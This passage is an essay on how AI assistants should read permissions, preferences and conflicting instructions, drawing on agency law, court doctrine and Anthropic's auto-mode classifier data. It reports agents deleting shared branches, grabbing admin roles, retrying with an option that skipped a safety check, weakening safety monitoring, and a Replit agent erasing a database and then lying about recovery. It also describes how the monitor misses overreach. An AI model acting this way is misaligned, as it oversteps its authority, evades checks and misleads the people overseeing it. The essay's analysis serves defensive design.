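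But more than eight times as many users had an interpreter rule as had explicitly allowed every command. If most of them had wanted to let the agent do anything, more would probably have allowed every command explicitly. It seems more likely that many were tired of prompts about running tests and didn't consider what else Python could do. The figures can't prove this, because they only cover the rules people wrote, not their reasons for writing them.

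Saved permissions can also last longer than users expect. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* described two different effects for the same option, "Yes, don't ask again". Choosing it for a shell command permanently allowed that command in that project folder, while choosing it for file edits allowed them only until the end of the session.

A saved rule is best read as a request not to be interrupted. It removes the agent's duty to ask, but it is poor evidence that the user wants everything the rule allows. A programmer who allows all Python commands has agreed not to be asked about test scripts, but has probably never thought about a script that empties a database. Anthropic's auto mode treats saved rules in roughly this way. It suspends rules broad enough to let any code run, because they would let commands skip its automated check, but leaves them in the user's settings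 for other modes.

### How a standing preference ends

Dana can end a preference at any time by clearly saying so, even if it took a series of bare decisions to establish. If she tells the assistant "Fridays are open now", she overrules all ten refusals at once.

A preference can also end because circumstances change. Under the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a human agent's authority ends when the principal revokes it, or when the agent should reasonably conclude from new circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the action. If Dana tells her assistant to renew her parking permit every month and then sells her car, the assistant should stop renewing the permit even though Dana has not withdrawn the instruction.

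Under the Restatement's rule, an agent who has good reason to think the principal would no longer agree must stop, but doesn't gain permission to do the opposite. The rule therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier conclusion that an assistant shouldn't act on its prediction of an unannounced change of mind. If Dana's reason for keeping Fridays free has plainly disappeared, the assistant may lose its authority to decline Friday meetings without telling her. It still has no authority to accept them, so it should show her the invitations.

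A decision doesn't lapse just because it is old. This is true of Dana's instruction to keep her address private, just as it is of a 50-year-old statute against theft. But an old decision is less reliable evidence of what Dana wants now, since she has had more time to change her mind. The assistant can therefore occasionally list the preferences it is still applying, starting with those she has gone longest without confirming.

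### Why should her latest word prevail?

AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction from its principal and helps the principal fix its mistakes. Most people would expect such an agent to follow today's instruction when it contradicts yesterday's.

The agent can't follow only what the principal wants now and ignore what they said before. Every instruction is in the past by the time the agent acts on it, so an agent that gave past instructions no weight would do nothing.

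The assistant should follow Dana's later instruction even if she has forgotten the reasons for her earlier one. In June she may no longer remember why she protected her Fridays in March, but the assistant should still do what she says in June. Dana usually does know more when she gives the later instruction, but if that were why it prevailed, the assistant could refuse today's instruction because she will presumably know still more next year and might disagree with it.

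A similar legal principle, *lex posterior derogat priori*, holds that a later law repeals an earlier one that conflicts with it. One justification is that lawmakers can know about the earlier law when they pass the later one, but not the reverse. Dana can likewise take her March decision into account in June. This is a better argument, but it isn't conclusive, because in March she could have foreseen that she might change her mind.

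The most convincing reason is that Dana would otherwise be unable to correct the agent. An assistant that gave all her decisions equal weight and followed the majority would become harder to correct the longer she used it. After 40 refusals, she would have to say "Fridays are open now" 40 times just to reach a tie.

This argument shows that the assistant must eventually follow her later instruction, but not that it must do so immediately. She can still easily correct an assistant that takes a minute to confirm a surprising instruction, but not one that takes a month.

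The hardest case is an instruction meant to limit later ones. Suppose Dana says in March, "Don't let me book anything on a Friday before the manuscript is finished, even if I beg." In May she asks for a Friday meeting. Refusing would respect a considered plan but take away her control over her own calendar, while simply agreeing would make the earlier instruction pointless. The assistant should probably remind her of what she said in March, ask whether she wants to go ahead, and follow her answer. This gives her earlier instruction some effect and still lets her change her mind.

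### When old and new decisions conflict

Dana will more often give an answer that doesn't match her earlier ones than say she has changed her mind about invitations. When she does, the assistant should first check whether the answers really conflict. It can use the reason model's consistency test, which *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) applies each time a new decision is added to the set.

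If Dana accepts a Friday call because the vendor's contract is about to expire, she has made an exception and her preference still stands. If she accepts an ordinary Friday call from a vendor, though she had no more reason to accept it than the meetings she refused, the assistant can't reconcile her decisions using the facts it has recorded.

Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, propose a procedure for courts in this position. In their definition, a later case overrules an earlier one if the earlier case was relevant to it, the two came out in opposite ways, and the later court had the power to overrule. Their procedure has three steps:

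1. Drop precedents that a court has overruled, along with those that the same court decided *per incuriam*, which here means against a binding precedent.
2. From the rest, keep those of the highest court.
3. Follow the most recent one.

They prove that the procedure gives exactly one answer if at least one binding precedent remains and no two of the highest court's remaining decisions count as simultaneous. Cases decided on the same day or even in the same week may count as simultaneous because the later court might not have had time to read the earlier judgment. If two such cases conflict, the procedure can return both answers.

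The follow-up paper, *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, traces how these exceptions interact. If a case that seemed to overrule a precedent was itself decided *per incuriam*, the precedent applies again. Like a lower court, Dana's assistant can't use this exception against its superior. So if she accepts a Friday meeting because she mistook the date, the assistant should point out the mistake rather than restore the old preference on its own.

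Under the procedure, one recent decision overrides any number of older ones. Under *jurisprudence constante*, one contrary case after ten consistent ones would hardly matter. For Dana, the right answer depends on what she said. "Yes, Fridays are fine now" overrules her earlier refusals immediately. A bare "yes" after ten refusals more likely means that she saw something in this invitation that the assistant missed. The assistant should accept that meeting, keep the preference for now, and ask her whether the "yes" was a one-off.

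Claude Code settles conflicts between saved rules differently. According to Anthropic, it first checks rules that forbid an action, then rules that require it to ask, then rules that allow the action, and it applies the first match. A prohibition from January therefore overrides a permission from June. This protects users who write a broad permission and forget that it covers something they had forbidden. But users who have changed their minds must remember that the old prohibition exists, then find and remove it.

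### Several principals who agree for different reasons

When the principal is a group, its members may support the same decision for different reasons. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the US Supreme Court said that if a majority of the justices agree on a result but no single reason has majority support, the holding is the position of those who supported the result on the narrowest grounds.

The Court applied this rule to its 1966 decision that a novel was not legally obscene. Two of the justices who supported that result thought the Constitution protected even obscene material. Three others thought it protected a book unless, among other things, the book was utterly without social value. Their view was narrower, so it was the holding. The rule makes sense here because the first two justices would also have protected any book that these three would protect, which makes five votes.

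The same reasoning works for a firm when each partner would allow everything that the stricter partners would allow. Suppose five partners vote on whether their agent may book client dinners without asking. One would allow any dinner, two would allow dinners up to $100 a head, and two would allow none. The agent may book dinners up to $100 a head, because three of the five partners support them and only one supports anything more expensive.

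The *Marks* rule fails when no view is narrower than the others. For example, none of the partners' reasons for refusing business-class tickets is a narrower version of another. For this reason, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. limited *Marks* in *King v. Palmer* (1991) to cases where one opinion is a logical subset of other, broader opinions.

The rule that the latest instruction prevails is also harder to apply to groups. If four partners approve a conference booking in the morning and the fifth objects at noon, the objection is the most recent message, but it isn't a new decision by the firm. The agent should treat all five messages as votes in one decision. If the partners later vote again and reject the booking, that decision replaces the first. The agent therefore needs to know when a vote has closed and how many partners must agree to reverse a decision, and the firm should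 settle both before the first disagreement.

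## When does extrapolation become overreach?

After ten refusals, Dana's assistant has a fairly good idea of how she likes to spend her Fridays. Suppose it notices that a colleague's budget reviews, which she accepted months ago, fall on the next three Fridays. The assistant may be right that she would rather spend those mornings writing, but canceling the reviews would change other people's plans in her name, which she has never let it do.

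What Dana would like is separate from what she permits, and an agent learns about each differently. Almost anything can be evidence of her preferences, including a sigh, a receipt or a remark to a friend, but only Dana can give permission. She can also permit things she dislikes. For example, she hates the annual compliance training, but the assistant may book it because she told it to. An agent overreaches when it treats a good guess about her preferences as permission to act on them, or when it goes beyond a permission she did give.

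### Actual and implied authority

Agency law sets the same limit for human agents. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that "the principal wishes the agent so to act".

This belief has to concern the agent's own action, not just the result. Dana might be glad to see the budget reviews end but still want to tell her colleague herself. The belief must also be reasonable and fit the principal's "manifestations" to the agent, meaning the words or conduct by which she shows the agent what she wants. A sincere but careless belief isn't enough, and neither is a correct guess based on something Dana never communicated to the assistant, such as a diary entry. The agent must also hold the belief when it acts, so it can't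 rely in June on permission given in March if it has since learned something that makes that permission doubtful.

Section 2.02 extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to achieving the principal's objectives. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a free law textbook, describes two kinds of actual authority: express authority for what the principal directed, and implied authority for the necessary and incidental acts. Someone who agrees to repair a car's brakes may order the parts without being told to, but may not open a laboratory to develop better brakes.

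The same section explains how to read unclear words. If the agent knows what the principal means by an expression, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent should read it as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context. For example, if Dana's assistant knows that she says "get rid of" when she wants files archived, that phrase gives it no authority to delete them, even if most people would take her to mean deletion.

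In one of the textbook's examples, an authorized act comes bundled with an unauthorized one. Paul asks Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, so Adam may sign a purchase agreement. But the seller, who bullied Paul in junior high, has added a clause that would send Paul's claims over the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause. The example comes from a real case in which the court ruled that a tax and estate planning lawyer had lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

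AI agents fill in many online forms, so they are likely to often encounter forms that combine an action the principal requested with one the principal did not request. If Dana asks her assistant to register her for a free webinar and the form also starts a paid membership, the assistant may register her only if it can leave out the membership.

### Applying agency law to AI

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority with the familiar computer science problem that nobody can list every constraint on what a system should do. In one example, a principal tells an agent to spend up to $100 to send a document overnight for arrival by 10 a.m., but doesn't name a carrier. The agent may reasonably choose a $95 service over a $75 one if the cheaper one has been unreliable. An agent who spends $150 exceeds its authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

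Another example is a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A request for groceries might imply authority to buy them at the best available price. But during an outbreak of bird flu, the best price may be very high, and the agent has to weigh the expense against going without eggs. How much authority the request implies therefore depends on circumstances the principal may not know about.

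In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a much more open instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user hasn't said which platform to use, which customers to approach or what kinds of deal to make. Kolt argues that an AI agent will have to interpret such instructions as human agents do, by reasonably inferring what the principal wants. Human agents sometimes also have a duty to seek clarification. On this view, the principal and agent work out the limits of the agent's authority as they go.

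Kolt also quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people who hold power on someone else's behalf are not permitted to use it for everything they could. For example, an assistant with Dana's email password can write to anyone as Dana, but she gave it the password so it could answer invitations.

Kolt suggests two ways to guide an AI agent's discretion. One is a duty of loyalty to the principal, and the other is to train agents to be uncertain about the principal's goals so that they ask more often. But uncertainty can't replace limits on authority, because an agent becomes less uncertain as it learns. After a year with Dana, her assistant might be 98% sure she would enjoy a certain conference, but it would still need her permission to pay the fee.

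*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, objects to the whole comparison. AI systems cannot make agreements, own property or lose a license, so the threat of liability doesn't keep them in line. They also follow rules set by their trainers, hosts and developers as well as their users, whereas agency law requires undivided loyalty to one principal. These are good reasons not to rely on agency law to make AI systems behave well. They are weaker reasons against using sections 2.01 and 2.02 as a standard for interpreting instructions, since Dana can judge whether her assistant read her words reasonably even if she can't sue it. However, software lacks one reason a courier has to be careful, which is that the courier may have to pay the extra $50.

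### How clear must permission for a large step be?

A well-known argument about large steps comes from *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023). The US Supreme Court ruled that a statute allowing the Secretary of Education to "waive or modify" student loan rules in an emergency did not allow the Secretary to cancel $430 billion of debt. Justice Barrett agreed and wrote separately to defend the major questions doctrine, which requires officials who claim an extraordinary power to show that Congress clearly gave it to them.

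The Volokh Conspiracy's *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?* reprints Barrett's example of a parent who hires a babysitter for the weekend, hands over a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter drives the children to an out-of-town amusement park, and they stay overnight in a hotel to ride the rollercoasters for two days. Barrett thought the parent probably had in mind something more like a trip to a local movie theater. In excerpts published by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, she adds that the trip could be reasonable if the parent had left park tickets on the counter or mentioned a $2,000 budget for the weekend. Supply Side Liberal's *Some Thoughts on Biden v. Nebraska* reprints her point that expecting clearer permission for such a trip isn't meant to discourage parents from delegating.

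An agent can use a principal's earlier decisions to judge what an instruction covers. If Dana tells her assistant to "make sure the team has a good time on Thursday", it may book a lunch but not a weekend in Lisbon. If she had forwarded a quote for the Lisbon trip that morning with the words "looks good", the instruction might cover the trip.

Barrett presented her conclusion as common sense, and Kevin Tobia, Daniel Walters and Brian Slocum tested this in *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024) by asking ordinary Americans about examples that the doctrine's defenders had used. They concluded that the answers undermined the claim that the doctrine reflects how ordinary people understand language. An AI agent should therefore be wary of assuming that everyone would understand an instruction as it does. Still, the parent's words can cover a trip that the parent would not welcome, so a sensible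 babysitter would consider both the words and the parent's likely wishes.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Justice Gorsuch explained the example differently. He pointed out that rollercoasters are fun, so the parent's words cover the trip. If one parent had said the same thing to the other, the trip might well have been fine. In his view, the trip goes too far because the babysitter is using someone else's authority, and people expect a clear statement before an agent does something extraordinary.

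Gorsuch supported this with old cases about human agents. In *Attwood v. Munnings* (1827), a man had authorized an agent to act "generally for him and in his name", but the court ruled that the agent couldn't accept certain debts for him because the written authorization did not expressly mention that power. In *Hawtayne v. Bourne* (1841), a mine's manager could not borrow money on the principal's credit, even in an emergency. Gorsuch also quoted a report of a 1765 decision on government searches, in which the judge said the law should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant".

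The two justices agree about the babysitter, but their approaches can lead to different results. Under Barrett's approach, an agent uses everything it knows to judge what the principal most likely meant. Under Gorsuch's, it presumes that it may not take a large step, and general words are not enough to overcome that presumption. Gorsuch's approach has an advantage for AI agents, because a capable model can nearly always find a reading of its instructions that covers what it is about to do. But the approach can also frustrate what a principal wanted. In *Attwood*, the man had apparently tried to hand over all his affairs, and the court still found that he had left something out.

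Gorsuch thought strict reading mattered especially for Congress because a President can veto its attempt to take a power back, while a private principal can withdraw an agent's authority if the agent goes too far. Dana can do the same, which weakens the case for reading her instructions strictly. But withdrawing authority doesn't restore a deleted file or recall a message, so when an act is irreversible, she has as much reason as Congress to insist on clear permission.

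In *Learning Resources*, President Trump relied on a 1977 emergency statute that allows a president to "regulate" imports. The Court ruled 6–3 that the statute did not authorize tariffs. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan and two other justices reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Ronald Levin thinks the doctrine now looks weaker, partly because Barrett describes her version as just ordinary interpretation. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about regulation, argues that the doctrine applies only when the claimed power is new and transformative, not whenever a lot of money is at stake.

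Agents can learn more from what the six justices agreed on. They all relied on the fact that when Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it does so expressly and with careful limits. They also noted that no president had used this statute to raise revenue before. Dana's assistant can look for similar clues. If Dana always names a limit when she lets it spend money, a vague instruction with no limit is probably not permission to spend. If it has held her card for a year and never booked travel with it, it should be suspicious of a sudden reason to think it may. A practice that she knows about and accepts would be evidence of permission.

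### How agents misread permission

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several cases adapted from the company's log of agents' mistakes. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a programming project and can be on the programmer's machine or a shared server. The agent issued a command to delete every server branch that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

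In a third case, which Anthropic reported in its later announcement about auto mode, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

The agents in Anthropic's examples tried to do what the users wanted but misjudged what the users had allowed. In the billing case, the user had even stated the limit in the instruction.

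The automated check in auto mode is a second model, called a classifier. Anthropic instructs it to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. This is close to section 2.01, because in both, authority has to come from what the principal communicates.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve actions it should block. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse at catching overreach. When Anthropic gave it only the commands, it missed the fewest overreaching actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it had no record of what they had authorized.

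Anthropic tested the full system on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its authority. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward. The system missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, and the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) but did not mention force-pushing, which overwrites the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern". The company tried rewording the classifier's instructions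 but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Dana's assistant would make the same mistake if Dana approved one $40 client lunch and the assistant then booked another without asking. It would be relying on a real permission without checking whether that permission covered the second lunch and its consequences.

Serious harm occurred in 6.3% of Anthropic's flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, but these rates also depend on what counts as permission. Anthropic had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The percentages count sessions with harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested. Separating the scales makes sense because deleting a database isn't overreach if its owner asked for that. But an agent can have implied authority for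 something nobody explicitly requested, so some of these harmful actions may have been within the agent's authority.

### Who corrects an agent that goes too far?

Courts also overreach, for instance by announcing a rule much broader than the case requires. The legal system has ways of correcting this, and a principal can correct an agent in roughly similar ways.

| What limits a court | Dana's equivalent | Main weakness |
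|---|---|---|
| The losing side can appeal | She can reverse what the assistant did | She may never hear about it |
| Judges publish their reasons | The assistant records which instruction it relied on | The record may be wrong |
| Later courts can read a broad ruling narrowly | A separate checker compares each act with her own words | It may mistake one permission for another |

Appeals work because the losing side knows it has lost and has a reason to complain. If the assistant wrongly turns away a vendor, the vendor will probably assume that Dana made the decision, so she would have to find the error herself.

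Published reasons help only if they are accurate. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides on programming with agents, describes a July 2025 accident on Replit, a coding platform. An agent erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, although the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It then falsely told the user that recovery was impossible. The agent's own account was the only record of what it had done. The slides recommend keeping a separate record of each action and checking it against what actually changed.

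A later court can narrow a ruling because it has the earlier judgment in front of it and did not write it. An agent that works from its own notes has no independent reader, and in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, those notes were usually too broad. The problem gets worse when one agent passes work to another, because the second agent receives the first one's instructions as if they came from the user, and every task looks authorized. Anthropic therefore has its classifier check the task when the first agent hands it over, while it can still be seen whether the user asked for it.

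Unlike a higher court, Dana can also withdraw the agent's authority. The American Law Institute's rules generally let a principal do this at any time, even if the principal and agent had agreed otherwise. The withdrawal takes effect when the agent has notice of it, so an AI agent that works for hours without checking for new messages is harder to stop.

Dana can also prevent overreach in advance, for example by refusing to give her assistant the password to her bank account. A supreme court can't do this with a trial judge, because it can reverse a ruling but can't stop the judge from writing it. The Replit agent could erase the database because it had working credentials and no technical restriction enforced the user's ban.

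The slides also recommend that an approval cover one exact action, never a goal, and work only once. In their example, it expires after 15 minutes. Approval to publish students' grades would lapse if a score or a recipient changed. The agent must not treat an approver's absence as permission. These rules would be too strict for lunch invitations, but the slides reserve exact approval for actions with serious outside effects, such as emailing people or publishing grades. They would let an agent read files and edit its own working copy automatically.

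Agency law has a less demanding rule for when a principal consents to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, such as accepting a commission from a seller. The agent must disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgment, and the consent must concern either a specific act or a specified type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. Dana's approvals of everyday matters could work the same way. She could let her assistant book client lunches under $50 without approving each one, but "do whatever you think best" would not specify any type of act.

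### Are narrow permissions and broad prohibitions enough?

Reading permissions narrowly and prohibitions broadly would have prevented some of these mistakes. The agent that cleaned up old branches would have deleted only local ones, or none. In another of Anthropic's examples, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing new software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. If it had read the refusal broadly, it would have treated the second attempt as prohibited too.

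But an agent can read permissions so narrowly that it can't do its job. A permission has to include the ordinary means of carrying it out, as section 2.02 provides. For example, permission to drive a package across the country has to include permission to buy gasoline.

Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions give some idea of how often extra caution leads to wrongful blocks. The classifier it tested runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a more careful check of whatever the first one flagged.

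| | Overreaching actions missed | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 actions overreach. The first stage alone would catch about one more of them than the full system, but would wrongly block about 810 more harmless actions. Using it alone would be better only if the average overreach did more than about 800 times as much harm as a needless block. Deleting a company's database could easily be that harmful, unlike accepting a lunch the principal didn't want. An agent should therefore read permissions more narrowly when a mistake would do more damage.

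Reading a prohibition too broadly also does harm, though the harm is often harder to see. Suppose Dana says, "Don't contact the client while the lawyers are reviewing the contract." The client then writes that he is about to board a plane for a meeting that she has cancelled. If the assistant applies her instruction to every message because that seems safe, it won't tell him about the cancellation, and he will fly out for nothing and be angry with Dana.

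Barrett used an old example of this problem, a law that punished "whoever drew blood in the streets". Nobody would apply it to a surgeon who opens a patient's vein to save his life. A prohibition should cover other ways of causing the harm it was meant to prevent, but not everything that fits its words. Dana was presumably worried that a message might interfere with the negotiations. Her instruction should stop the assistant from discussing the contract with the client's lawyer, whom she didn't mention, but probably not from telling the client that the meeting is canceled.

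An agent can also overreach by treating a broad prohibition as permission to enforce it against other people. If Dana says "no vendor calls this month", she limits what her assistant may accept, but she doesn't authorize it to block vendors' email addresses or cancel her colleagues' calls with them. The same mistake could lead the assistant to cancel the budget reviews because Dana keeps Fridays for writing.

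Some instructions are both permissions and prohibitions. "Keep my Fridays clear" allows the assistant to decline invitations and forbids it to accept them. Suppose a former colleague who is in town for one day suggests coffee on Friday. If the assistant reads the prohibition broadly, it can't accept on its own, and if it also reads the permission narrowly, it may not be allowed to decline on its own either. Leaving the invitation unanswered would have the same effect as declining it once Friday has passed.

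## When should the agent ask instead of inferring?

If Dana's assistant isn't allowed to accept or decline coffee with the former colleague, it has to ask her. More often, it can choose between asking and making a reasonable guess. U.S. federal courts have a similar choice when a case depends on a point of state law that the state's courts haven't settled.

### Predict or certify?

Federal courts must apply state law to most of the disputes they hear between people from different states. If the state's highest court hasn't ruled on a point, the federal judges can predict what it would hold. Ripple and Gallagher (2020), in *Certification Comes of Age*, describe a prediction that failed. In 1993 a federal appeals court predicted that Wisconsin's Supreme Court would reject a broad reading of the doctrine of informed consent, but the Wisconsin court adopted that reading two years later.

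The alternative is to certify the question, which means sending it to the state's highest court and waiting for an answer. In *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when this makes sense. Shareholders of a Florida company claimed that its president had leaked poor profit forecasts to investors, who then sold 83,000 shares before the news came out. The shareholders sued in New York, and a federal appeals court there ruled that Florida "would probably" hold the investors liable, as a New York court had done in a similar case.

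The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider whether to certify the question, meaning ask Florida's highest court to answer it. The question was new and unsettled in Florida law, and federal judges in New York were "outsiders" to the law of a distant state. The Court added that doubt about state law doesn't oblige a federal court to certify. Justice Rehnquist agreed, but stressed that certifying takes more time and money than deciding. He thought a court was free to answer the question itself if it could do so from the materials at hand. He noted that the defendants first asked for certification after losing their appeal, more than two years into the litigation.

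The lower courts in *Arizonans for Official English v. Arizona*, a 1997 U.S. Supreme Court case, had been too sure of their reading of a ballot measure. Arizona's voters had made English the language of all government business, and a state employee who used Spanish at work challenged the measure. The state's Attorney General read it narrowly and asked the federal courts to certify the question of its meaning to the Arizona Supreme Court. The federal courts refused because they found the text "plain", and they held the measure unconstitutional. But the measure's sponsors later told the U.S. Supreme Court that the Attorney General had read it correctly.

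The Supreme Court wrote that a federal court needs only a novel, unsettled question of state law, not "unique circumstances", to certify the question, which means asking the state's highest court to answer it. It urged particular caution before striking down a state law that the state's highest court has not yet interpreted, because a mistake causes friction between the state and federal governments. An agent can also be sure that an instruction is plain when the person who gave it meant something else.

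Critics of certification complain about delay and the burden on state courts. Ripple and Gallagher report that state courts took a little over nine months on average in the last four cases they answered for the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. Older estimates of about 15 months rest on cases from 1963 to 1975. Some judges who answered a 1995 survey feared that certified questions would crowd state dockets. A state court may also decline to answer, as Tennessee's did after keeping one set of questions for seven months.

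Most states protect themselves by accepting a certified question only if its answer could determine the outcome of the case and no controlling precedent already supplies it. Dana's assistant could apply the same two tests before asking her anything. She can answer in a minute instead of nine months, which is a reason to ask her more readily. But an agent can also ask far more often. Even the Ninth Circuit, which certified more questions than any other federal appeals court, sent only 84 in about five years, and a programmer may get that many permission requests in a day.

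### A rule for asking

A simple calculation can help the assistant decide. Let p be the chance that it has misread what Dana wants, L the loss if it acts on the misreading, and c the cost of interrupting her. If it acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks and her answer always reveals the mistake, the only cost is c. It should therefore ask when

p × L > c

Suppose an interruption takes one minute of Dana's time, so c = 1. The assistant is choosing a font for her slides, and there is a 10% chance that she will dislike its choice and spend a minute changing it. Then p × L = 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which is less than c, so the assistant should choose a font without asking. Now suppose it is about to delete some files permanently. It is 99% sure that she doesn't need them, but if she does, she will lose ten hours (600 minutes) of work. Then p × L = 0.01 × 600 = 6, which is greater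 than c, so it should ask, even though it is much surer about the files than about the font.

This calculation applies only to acts that Dana has authorized, however small p is.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) uses a more general version. For each possible answer, the agent works out the best action it could then take and how good the result would be. It averages these values, weighting each by how likely the answer is, and subtracts the value of the best action it could take without asking. If the difference outweighs the burden of asking, it asks. A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, so the assistant needn't ask whether Dana prefers a window or an aisle seat when only middle seats are left. The states' requirement that an answer could determine the outcome excludes the same kind of question.

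Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned those alternatives by hand for each task.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the method for customer-service agents, but with less encouraging results. Compared with letting the agents ask freely, it slightly increased the burden on users, and the agents did slightly worse at their tasks. This may be because an agent has to estimate the value of a question itself, and a poor estimate can make a needless question look worthwhile.

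### If the principal answers by reflex

The rule so far assumes that Dana reads the question. Let q be the chance that her answer catches the mistake. Asking then costs c and leaves an expected loss of (1 − q) × p × L from mistakes she misses, so the assistant should ask only when

q × p × L > c

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, q was 13.6%. At that rate, asking about the deletion prevents an expected loss of 0.136 × 6 = 0.82 minutes, which is less than the minute it takes to ask.

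The value of q depends heavily on how the question looks. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. Across about 409,000 decisions, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands. They missed the most deceptive command 64.7% of the time. It hid a data leak behind a familiar script name, although the log above the prompt displayed the harmful code. Players knew to expect threats, which made up about a third of the commands, so they were probably more alert than people at work. The table applies these rates to the deletion.

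| Who answers | Chance of catching the mistake (q) | Expected minutes saved by asking (6q) |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.30 |
| All testers | 13.6% | 0.82 |
| Testers early in a session | 17% | 1.02 |
| Players shown the deceptive command | 35.3% | 2.12 |
| Players shown an obviously destructive command | 88.3% | 5.30 |

A full calculation would also count wrongful refusals. Players blocked a harmless command to clear out old build files 45% of the time.

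A low q doesn't make it safe to delete the files without asking. When q is 13.6%, the expected loss is 6 minutes if the assistant deletes them right away and about 6.2 minutes if it asks first. Both options are bad, so the assistant should look for a third.

### Reversible steps and better questions

The assistant could move the files to a folder that it empties after 30 days. If Dana notices a missing file in time and can restore it in five minutes, the expected loss falls from 6 minutes to 0.05 minutes, and the assistant no longer needs to interrupt her. Anthropic uses this idea in auto mode. The agent can edit files inside a project without a safety check because version control records the edits for the user to review. When the safety check blocks a riskier action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system asks the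 user.

If the assistant still has to ask, it can word the question so that Dana is more likely to spot a mistake. She might reflexively say yes to "Delete the old drafts?", but "Permanently delete 40 drafts, including two you opened yesterday?" gives her a reason to stop. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. The assistant could also combine several small requests into one plan, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands.

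Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents could manage with fewer questions. They gave eight models customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. For example, a shopper might ask for "milks & creams" without mentioning a dietary requirement or a price limit. The researchers scored each question from 1 to 3 units of user attention, giving a higher score if it was hard to read or if the agent could have found the answer itself. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, human judges who picked one as taking more effort agreed with the score 75% of the time.

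Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73%, and the agents kept 86 to 94% of the task score they got with unlimited questions. Whether the lower score is acceptable depends on the task. A shopper might accept a slightly worse carton of milk to avoid answering more questions, but a patient shouldn't accept a worse diagnosis for the same reason.

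When agents also checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand on the user's attention fell by another 13%, with little loss in the task score. Checking questions without the record made both the scores and the questions worse. The record kept the user's own words separate from facts the agent had looked up, so the agent wouldn't mistake "a larger size is in stock" for "the user wants a larger size".

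### Asking about the general rule

One answer can also settle many cases. The font question isn't worth a minute of Dana's time for one set of slides. But if the same question will come up 30 times this year, the expected loss is 30 × 0.1 = 3 minutes, and the assistant should ask once which font she prefers. Certification has a similar benefit, because the state court's answer can guide later cases too.

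General answers also have risks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested a system in which users decided in advance, for each kind of consequence, whether the agent should always go ahead, never go ahead or ask each time. The system blocked fewer overreaching actions than case-by-case approval. Of the 148 overreaching actions that agents carried out under it, only 15 ran automatically and users approved the other 133 when asked, so bad general rules were not the main cause. But three of the categories contained both actions the task required and actions that overreached, so no single rule could have been right for everything in them.

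The assistant should therefore include a likely exception when it asks about a rule. If it asks, "Should I decline all vendor meetings on Fridays?", Dana will probably give a quick "yes". Adding "even if a contract expires that day" prompts Dana to consider a case where the rule might be wrong.

### Do agents ask when they should?

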